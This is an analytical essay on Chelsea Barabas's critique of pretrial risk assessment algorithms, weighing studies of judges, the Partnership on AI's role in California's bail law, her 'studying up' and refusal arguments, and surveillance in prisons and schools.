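In the example, jailing everyone with a flag would prevent 10 arrests for violence, but it would also jail 98 people who would have had no such arrest, and another 10 arrests would happen anyway. An AUC cannot show whether this tradeoff is acceptable. That depends on how likely harm must be before the state may jail someone it has not convicted. If harm must be more likely than not, nobody in the example meets the threshold.

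The defenders' best answer is that courts already jail people. If a court will detain 108 of the 1,000 regardless, choosing them at random would include about two of the 20 people whom police would have arrested for violence, while using the tool would include ten. But this comparison holds the number of detentions fixed, and Barabas and her co-authors wanted to change that number. Doyle told The Intercept in 2020 that the simplest route to better outcomes was to require prosecutors to prove dangerousness at a substantial hearing before a court could jail anyone, which would make detention laborious instead of automatic.

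A person can accept most of both positions. The law professor Sandra Mayson endorsed the open letter from which Desmarais, Monahan and Austin developed their article. In the same Intercept report, however, she called the tools very good for general policy, such as deciding which kinds of defendants can go home without seeing a judge, but "completely incapable" of showing enough risk in an individual case to warrant detention. On this view, a court could use the ranking to release the 892 quickly but would need other evidence to detain any of the 108.

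Sometimes a risk assessment tool seems to rank defendants poorly. The Intercept reported that in Cook County, Illinois, 99 percent of released defendants whom the PSA had rated high risk faced no new charge for a violent crime. The share was virtually the same for those with moderate or low scores. Judges may have released only the safest of the high-risk defendants, which would hide a real difference. Still, a court can't assume that a tool will rank its defendants well just because it did so elsewhere.

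### The tools in use

The strongest evidence that the algorithms predict better than judges comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of what happens when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city override the algorithm's recommendation. Like the bail studies that Barabas and her co-authors had cited in 2018, it relied on cases reaching strict and lenient judges more or less at random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used this near-random assignment to estimate how much misconduct each judge would have seen by following the algorithm while releasing the same number of people.

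Overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the mean. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance. The results were similar when the economists counted only new violent crime. These findings support the defenders' case and are hard to reconcile with "virtually useless". They can't be used to decide how many people a court should detain, because the method holds each judge's release rate fixed.

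The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money than the weaker judges, and court records show that they ordered treatment or counselling more often. Their approach is closer to what Barabas wanted in 2018, when she asked courts to find out what people need.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, compared judges who usually followed a tool's release recommendations with judges who seldom did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, with no difference in recidivism and smaller racial gaps in detention. Defenders of risk assessment can fairly say that following the tool would free many people safely. But a judge who follows many release recommendations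 is, almost by definition, lenient, so one would expect the same figures if courts could safely release more people with or without a score.

Experiments measure the effect of the tool itself more directly. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges the PSA in some cases and withheld it in others between 2017 and 2019. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the score made a negligible difference to judges' decisions overall, though judges became more lenient towards women. This result doesn't support the hope that risk scores will greatly reduce jail populations or the fear that they will greatly increase them.

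A newer trial found a larger effect. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges were randomly assigned to see or not see each defendant's PSA. The judges ruled on paper files without hearing from anyone. Based on totals calculated from the study's counts, they required no cash bail from about 18 percent of defendants without the PSA and about 24 percent with it. Over two years, about 16 and 17 percent of these groups, respectively, had a new arrest or citation, a difference that could be due to chance. These results support the defenders of risk assessment. But judges who saw the PSA still set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1 percent of all cases, compared with 52.7 percent when they did not see it.

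Imai's colleagues include James Greiner, whom Barabas and her co-authors had cited on the shortage of experiments in courts. The group also took up a complaint that Barabas had made in 2018, writing that a risk score estimates what a person will do if released and ignores what bail or jail would change. They propose "triage scores" that would sort people into those whom bail would stop from offending, those who would not offend either way, those who would offend either way, and those whom bail would make more likely to offend. They have not built such a tool for any court. The proposal revives the idea of redesigning risk assessment, an idea that Barabas had abandoned by then.

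Whole-system reforms are harder to interpret. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which publishes guidance on the PSA, reports in *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023) that New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by more than 6,000 after the state adopted the tool, without an associated rise in crime. In Yakima County, Washington, the release rate rose from 53 to 73 percent. Both places changed other rules at the same time, and the group admits that most studies can't isolate the tool's effect. The same problem affects the jail reductions in New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, described in the Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026). Barabas and her co-authors made this objection in 2019, and it still stands for these cases.

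The effects of risk assessment can also fade. After Kentucky made it mandatory in 2011, releases without cash bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who measured the change, told The Intercept that judges were returning to their old habits. Another study found that, among defendants with moderate scores, they were more likely to override the tool's recommendation and set cash bail if the defendant was Black than if the defendant was white.

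Interviews help explain why judges use scores so unevenly. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44 percent of those who handled pretrial hearings there. The judges cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased the pressure of heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. This is the best support for the fear that scores can make detention seem more legitimate. But interviews can't establish how often judges use scores this way, or whether the same judges would have been just as harsh without them.

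### The Partnership on AI and California's bail law

The Media Lab's researchers had already argued over this question among themselves and with the technology industry. Rodrigo Ochigame, an MIT doctoral student who worked in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months and signed the 2019 statement, described the dispute in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, December 2019).

It concerned California's Senate Bill 10, which was to replace cash bail with expanded use of risk assessment. The bill required the state's Judicial Council to address bias in the tools. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI, a group founded by Microsoft, Google/DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon, asked its academic members, including the Media Lab, to help write a statement to the council. Ochigame and three colleagues, unnamed in the article, objected that the draft treated risk assessment as a technical problem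 that better data could solve. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. So at least some of the lab's researchers had come to oppose the tools more than six months before the public statement.

In the final version, as Ochigame quotes it, the Partnership set out "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", which covered valid data, bias, staff training, transparency and evaluation after a tool goes into use. It added that many experts thought a court could never justly detain someone on a score alone, without an individualized hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession", though it is close to what Mayson and Doyle said about hearings. Barabas and her co-authors differed from the Partnership mainly in thinking that no set of conditions for using the tools would be enough.

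Ito privately agreed with some of the criticism. He complained to a hedge fund manager that the Partnership would "water down" the lab's warnings about pretrial scores, but the lab did not leave.

Senate Bill 10 never took effect. The bail industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the law. Bail companies had campaigned to save their business, and some civil rights groups had opposed the law because of its risk assessments, so the result does not clearly show what voters thought of the tools.

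Ochigame concluded from the episode that technology companies paid for research on "ethical AI" because it steered the debate towards voluntary principles or mandatory technical adjustments that cost companies little, and away from legal restrictions on the technology. The clearest example is facial recognition. Microsoft lobbied for laws requiring bias tests, while several cities banned the police from using facial recognition.

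The pretrial case fits this theory less well. Ochigame acknowledges that none of the Partnership's major firms sold pretrial tools, so they had little to lose directly from a ban. Technology investors provided most of the funding for the MIT and Harvard programme that Ochigame criticises, but it employed Barabas while she wrote against the tools, so industry money did not prevent that work. The emails in the article are better evidence that the Partnership softened its members' objections than that it did so to protect its founders' profits.

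Ochigame had left Ito's group on 15 August 2019, just after Ito apologised for accepting money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier whom prosecutors had charged with sex trafficking girls. Epstein had given money to the Media Lab and to Ito's own venture funds after pleading guilty to an earlier offence in Florida. Ito, who directed the research group and had signed the statement, resigned from MIT that September, within weeks of the statement's release. He also gave up a visiting post at Harvard Law School and several board seats.

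## Position since 2020: study the powerful and refuse some data work

### Studying up

In 2019 Barabas told courts to stop scoring defendants before trial. In January 2020 she, Doyle, Dinakar and JB Rubinovitz proposed in *Studying Up* what researchers with access to court data should do instead. They called on people who study the fairness of algorithms to turn their research "upward", towards those who hold authority in the court system.

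The phrase comes from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who pointed out in 1972 that anthropologists had written a great deal about people with little power and very little about the elites who governed them. Barabas and her co-authors saw the same habit in fairness research. Someone who audits a pretrial tool normally starts from the court's records and the court's question, how risky each defendant is, and then checks whether the answers are equally good for every group. Such an audit can at most produce a fairer score for defendants. Barabas thought the jails were full mainly because judges detain people whom the law tells them to release. If so, a fairer score does not address the cause and helps the court look as if it is dealing with the problem.

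Access to data reinforces the habit. In *Refusal in Data Ethics*, Barabas (2022) described the institutions that hold data as gatekeepers that subtly shape what researchers study. Her own team's experience is a single but clear example. The team had obtained court records to study trends in bail decisions, but the state paused the project because it considered questions about judges too politically risky, according to the team's notes, *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*.

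Barabas credits the change of direction to a group of community organisers. In 2016 she and other researchers planned a platform for auditing the accuracy and bias of risk assessments, and asked the organisers to help design it. The organisers declined, saying that the main problem was judges, not the tools' accuracy, and that the same court data could show how judges decide whom to release. This happened early in the project, so her three positions probably overlapped more than their publication dates suggest.

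### A risk score for judges

The researchers dropped the audit platform and built a tool that scores judges. It predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution, whereas pretrial tools usually predict a defendant's "failure to appear". The team defined failure to adhere as a bail decision that keeps someone in jail for more than 48 hours. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge had to set bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the person was still in jail 24 hours later. The team treated anyone still in jail after that review period because they couldn't afford bail as detained without due process.

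The bail decisions came from the records of the paused study. Courts collect personal details such as age, marital status and education about defendants but not judges, so the team searched the web by hand for the judges' details. They wanted to see whether such details predict a judge's behaviour as well as they predict a defendant's.

After removing invalid entries and outliers, they chose which facts to use with a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in the data with the counts one would expect if a fact had nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 bail decisions lead to more than 48 hours in jail, and that judges over 60 made 400 of the decisions. If age were irrelevant, about 120 of those 400 would lead to long detention. If 160 do, then

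χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count ≈ 32

where the sum runs over the four combinations of age group and result. Chance alone would push the figure above 3.84 only one time in 20, so age looks useful for prediction. That doesn't mean that age makes judges harsher. Barabas had criticised developers in 2018 for choosing facts on this basis, and here her own team did the same.

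They then tried three kinds of model. The first was logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The second was a random forest, like the one in the Philadelphia supervision trial. The third was a stochastic boosting machine, which also combines decision trees but builds them one after another, each on a random part of the data, to correct the errors left by earlier trees. The boosting machine did best, with an AUC of 79 percent. HunchLab, a tool police have used to predict crime, relied on the same type of model.

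The team called this a substantial improvement on tools that score defendants, and cited 65 percent for COMPAS and 66.4 percent for the PSA. But the COMPAS figure is an accuracy rate, the share of predictions that are right, and can't be compared with an AUC. If 30 of 100 bail decisions lead to long detention, a program that predicts "no long detention" every time is 70 percent accurate, but its AUC is 50 percent because it ranks nobody above anybody else.

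The PSA figure is an AUC, but for predicting a different event. Whether a defendant misses court can depend on an illness or a late bus months later. A judge sets bail repeatedly, often in much the same way, so a higher AUC may only mean that judges are easier to predict than defendants. The team also picked the boosting machine because it had the highest AUC. Choosing a model this way overstates its performance unless somebody then tests it on new cases, and the team mentions no such test. They were right that their tool is more open than COMPAS, since they shared the model itself, but the PSA's scoring rules are public too.

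A judge might also object to the outcome the tool measures. If the judge reviews someone's bail on time and leaves it unchanged, that person could still be in jail after 48 hours, and the tool would count that as a failure to adhere. Or suppose two judges follow the same rule, but one works the shifts when police bring in the most serious cases. Of every 100 defendants, 40 stay in jail under that judge and 10 under the other. Unless the model fully accounts for the charges, it will attribute the difference to the judges.

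Defendants can make similar complaints about arrest records, which is a large part of why the tool is persuasive. Barabas wrote that she wanted to move the conversation from the risk defendants pose to the accountability of the people who jail them. The tool makes that point well, since anyone who finds it unfair to rate a judge by marital status has to explain why courts may rate a defendant that way. It would be poor evidence that a particular judge had broken the law, because showing that would require the case file.

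### How others used the idea

Other researchers soon applied the idea outside the courts. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) applied it to the data sets used to train AI. Much research on these data sets looks for bias in the workers who label them and proposes ways to detect or limit their personal judgments. Miceli and colleagues replied that these workers are usually badly paid contractors who apply categories given to them by managers and clients. A study that looks only for the workers' prejudices therefore misses the people who chose the categories.

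Miceli and colleagues open with Facebook's "real name" policy, under which an algorithm cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because it didn't recognise their names as real. More varied training data might have prevented many of the errors, but it wouldn't settle who decides what counts as a real name, or whether Facebook needs such a policy. They think research has concentrated on correcting biased data at the expense of those other questions, though they don't object to correcting it.

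*Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) applied the approach to Google's image search, partly by studying how the algorithm treats powerful people in the technology industry. Teachers have also adopted it. In *Power, Data, and Studying Up*, a course exercise, students read about landlords who use software to predict which tenants will pay their rent, then suggest what data one could collect about the landlords.

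The most useful counterargument came from *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, a paper by Rediet Abebe and colleagues at the same 2020 conference. They accepted that technical work often treats an unjust status quo as fixed, but argued that formal methods can still serve people who want fundamental change. Measurement can diagnose a problem, and writing a decision as a formula forces an institution to state its goal. A proof can show that no technical fix will work, and studying an algorithm can draw public attention to an injustice much older than the algorithm. Abebe's co-authors included Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, whose proof about fairness Barabas had cited in 2018.

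The COMPAS dispute supports them, since it took measurement to reveal the unequal errors and a proof to show that tuning the algorithm could not simply remove them. The judge tool also uses formal methods to diagnose a problem. The two groups therefore disagree more about whom to measure and who should choose the question than about whether to measure.

### The open letter on predicting criminality

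In June 2020 Barabas helped write an open letter, *Abolish the #TechToPrisonPipeline*, with Audrey Beard, Theodora Dryer, Beth Semel and others who called themselves the Coalition for Critical Technology. Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania had announced software that its researchers said could predict from a picture of a face whether someone was likely to be a criminal. The university said Springer, a large academic publisher, would publish their paper on it. The coalition asked Springer to withdraw the offer and asked all publishers to stop publishing such research. More than a thousand people signed the letter. Springer said it had already rejected the paper, so the letter probably didn't cause the rejection.

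The scientific part of the argument is strong, because the flaw in arrest records that Barabas had criticised in 2019 also affects software that reads faces. For example, two ethnic groups of 1,000 people might each include 100 who break the law, but police who watch the first group more closely might arrest 50 of its lawbreakers and only 10 of the second group's. Software trained on photographs of those 60 people would rate faces typical of the first group as five times as likely to be "criminal". It would seem to work if the researchers tested it on further arrests by the same police. Barabas described this as seeing a criminal pathology in the shared circumstances of people whom police unjustly single out.

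The argument doesn't fully support the demand on publishers. A reviewer who understands the flaw has a good reason to reject any paper that claims to predict criminality from a face. Ruling out a whole category of research in advance is harder to justify, because someone who wants to show that such software fails may need to train it on the same records. Barabas held the journals responsible, writing that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it," a line the MIT Media Lab quotes.

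### Refusing data work

Barabas developed the case for refusal in a magazine essay that October and then in *Refusal in Data Ethics*. By refusal she means turning down a research request, or its framing, and proposing different questions. She borrows the term "secondhand refusal" from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin to describe a computer scientist refusing on behalf of people who never got the chance. For example, a researcher can decline to work for a court whose database defendants can't opt out of.

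Barabas had been refused herself when her team met leaders of the Massachusetts Bail Fund and suggested studies using its data. The leaders responded mostly with silence. Towards the end of the meeting, Atara Rich-Shea, the fund's executive director, explained that researchers often brought the fund their own questions, most of which harmed the people it served. Some studies sorted people into those who deserved help and those who didn't. The fund would not share data without some control over its use. Barabas says the conversations that followed improved her team's questions.

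A state official later suggested that the team use court data to evaluate pretrial electronic monitoring. They were tempted, because the work might have led to the records they wanted. They consulted James Kilgore, a researcher who campaigns against electronic monitoring. Kilgore pointed them to the Florida study by Bales and colleagues, and objected that its 122 facts about each offender left out employment, housing and the strictness of the supervising officer, which many people consider the main influences on reoffending. The team decided against the project because they worried that the courts' data would hide the harm monitoring does and drown out campaigners against it.

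In 2018 Barabas had cited this Florida study as an example of the research that courts needed. Kilgore's criticism is fair, but it is as much a reason to collect better data as to refuse the work. Researchers could, for instance, ask people who wear the tags about their jobs and homes.

Barabas also changed her mind about experiments. In 2018 she had cited James Greiner on the shortage of randomised trials in the courts. In 2020 Greiner's Access to Justice Lab at Harvard launched a study of whether having a lawyer at the first court appearance makes release more likely. As Covid-19 spread through jails, a network of bail funds brought its concerns to Barabas and other researchers. She sided with Katy Naples-Mitchell of Harvard Law School's Houston Institute, who argued that good evidence for lawyers already existed and that the money should be spent on providing them. Naples-Mitchell also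 observed that governments ask for far more proof before they undo a punitive policy than before they expand one.

Barabas doesn't discuss whether there were enough lawyers for every defendant, and whether the trial was wrong depends partly on that. If there were enough, withholding them from some defendants during an epidemic would be very hard to defend. If there were too few, some defendants would have gone without one anyway, and drawing lots is a reasonable way to decide who gets one. Naples-Mitchell's argument also relies on the results of earlier research, so it can't support a general refusal to do such studies.

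Barabas supports some kinds of data work. In 2018 CourtWatch MA, a volunteer project, began recording what judges and prosecutors do in Massachusetts courtrooms. The public couldn't bring in phones or computers, so volunteers took notes by hand. Barabas and a few others worked out how to enter and clean the data, and recruited students to type it in. The organisers had chosen the goals, and the researchers did tedious work that would win them little credit in computer science. She thinks this is the right division of labour.

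A careful researcher's refusal may leave the job to a less careful one. Barabas doesn't address this concern directly in the article, but parts of her argument bear on it. Skilled technical people are in demand, so an agency may agree to change the question to keep them, and she values this renegotiation more than simply walking away. She admits that it is easier for a Google engineer than for an hourly data-entry worker. She also believes that computational work can make punishment look neutral and scientific. If so, campaigners may find it easier to defeat a crude tool from an obscure vendor than a polished one from Harvard or MIT.

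This won't always hold, because the official who wanted the monitoring study could have asked someone else, and a worse study with the same conclusion might have served just as well. Refusal can also give up benefits. In the Utah trial, judges who saw the PSA released somewhat more people without cash bail, which wouldn't have happened if everyone had declined to build it.

### Prison phone calls and the dissertation

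Barabas's main example of technology that researchers should refuse to improve is Verus, from LEO Technologies. It transcribes prisoners' phone calls in real time and alerts staff to keywords. When Covid-19 reached the prisons, the company marketed Verus as a way to hear "cries for help from vulnerable inmates". The successes it reported included a search for "coughing" that turned up someone who said inmates would cough on guards, and a search for "kill him" that supposedly found plans to murder anyone with the virus.

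Barabas argued that prisons had bought a way to portray sick people as a threat when those people needed tests and treatment, while infection and death rates climbed to between three and five times those outside. Scott Kernan, LEO's chief executive, said the company only shows prisons where a phrase occurs in a call, and that what they do next is "purely out of our control." Barabas sees this as typical of an engineering culture in which people treat the use of their product as someone else's responsibility. She thinks a more accurate transcript wouldn't help, because the prison would still decide how to interpret a mention of a cough.

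She returned to Verus in *Care as (Re)Capture*, published online in May 2023 and in a 2024 issue of *New Media & Society*. In it, she examined how data-driven technology helps the state defend its prisons in a crisis. According to MIT Media Lab's *Chelsea Barabas Publishes "Care as (re)capture"* (2023), she found that officials used the software to produce accounts that cast prisoners as dangerous and protected prisons from liability for neglect. She also wanted to broaden "data colonialism", a term other scholars had mostly used for companies that profit by extracting people's data. She argued that the state gains too, because the technology helps it absorb the demands of protest movements.

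The case shows how a company and its customers described the software. It is weaker evidence about health, because prisons were crowded and short of care with or without Verus, and the death rates can't show what spending the money on testing would have achieved.

In her doctoral dissertation, *Uninventing Carceral Technology*, Barabas (2023) examined what it would take for people to stop making such tools. She took the idea of "un-inventing" a technology from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, and hoped to change the institutions, relationships and personal habits behind computing "to the point that harmful algorithms are no longer created." UT Austin School of Information's *Bullard Postdoctoral Fellow* describes her methods as participatory action research, in which the people affected help to run the study, and speculative design, in which designers make imaginary objects or systems to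 provoke discussion. The "four experiments" in the dissertation's subtitle are therefore not controlled trials. Such methods can produce new questions and working relationships, but they can't measure how much a tool harms people or how often a refusal prevents a tool from being made. According to the same profile, *Refusal in Data Ethics* received an honourable mention for the 2024 Nicholas C. Mullins Prize, an award for graduate students' writing on science and technology.

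### Schools, artists and Houston

Since her doctorate, Barabas has worked more with artists and organisers than with court data. She is an author of *Dear Laura*, a short 2025 conference paper on "ethnographic lettering" as a critical technical practice, meaning technical work in which designers also question their field's assumptions. Most of her recent projects are about schools.

Barabas helped run the No Data About Us Without Us Fellowship with the Edgelands Institute and the NOTICE Coalition. The fellowship brought together eight organisers, artists and educators from Houston, Chicago and the Twin Cities. The Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, a Minnesota group, originally designed the programme for parents. The fellows investigated how schools use technology to watch and discipline young people, and responded with workshops, youth training, poetry, puppetry and portraits.

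Barabas and Clarence Okoh, another leader of the coalition, described the fellowship in *No Data About Us Without Us*, an essay of 7 October 2025 for the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme. Their examples include a Florida school district that worked with police to keep secret databases of "at-risk youth", and sensors in school bathrooms that listen for bullying and detect vaping. They also cite a survey of 3,000 teachers in which nearly 90 percent reported some form of AI surveillance at their school. In both this essay and *Refusal in Data Ethics*, the AI is software that institutions use to watch and sort people. Barabas doesn't discuss AI alignment or the dangers of more capable general-purpose systems in either work.

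Barabas and Okoh open the essay by asking whom to call "when AI labels your child a criminal". They describe a 14-year-old boy in Texas whom police arrested at school in September 2024 over a joke on social media, and who spent three days in juvenile detention. They don't identify any software that flagged the joke, however, so the story is better evidence of harsh policing in schools than of what AI adds to it. The Florida databases, which used risk scores to label children as future criminals, are more like the pretrial tools that Barabas had opposed.

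In Houston she also worked on the Glitch Lab artist residency, according to the Social Science Research Council. The Edgelands Institute's *Glitch Lab Residency Art Show* (2025) lists the week of public events at a gallery that closed the residency in November 2025. Simone Browne, who wrote a history of the surveillance of Black people, gave a talk, and other sessions covered taking back personal data and teaching in the age of AI.

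Barabas could use records the courts already kept to scrutinize judges. The fellowship's results are harder to measure, and she and Okoh do not name any school that has given up a surveillance system because of it. They call this kind of work fragile because few foundations will pay for it and policymakers soon lose interest.
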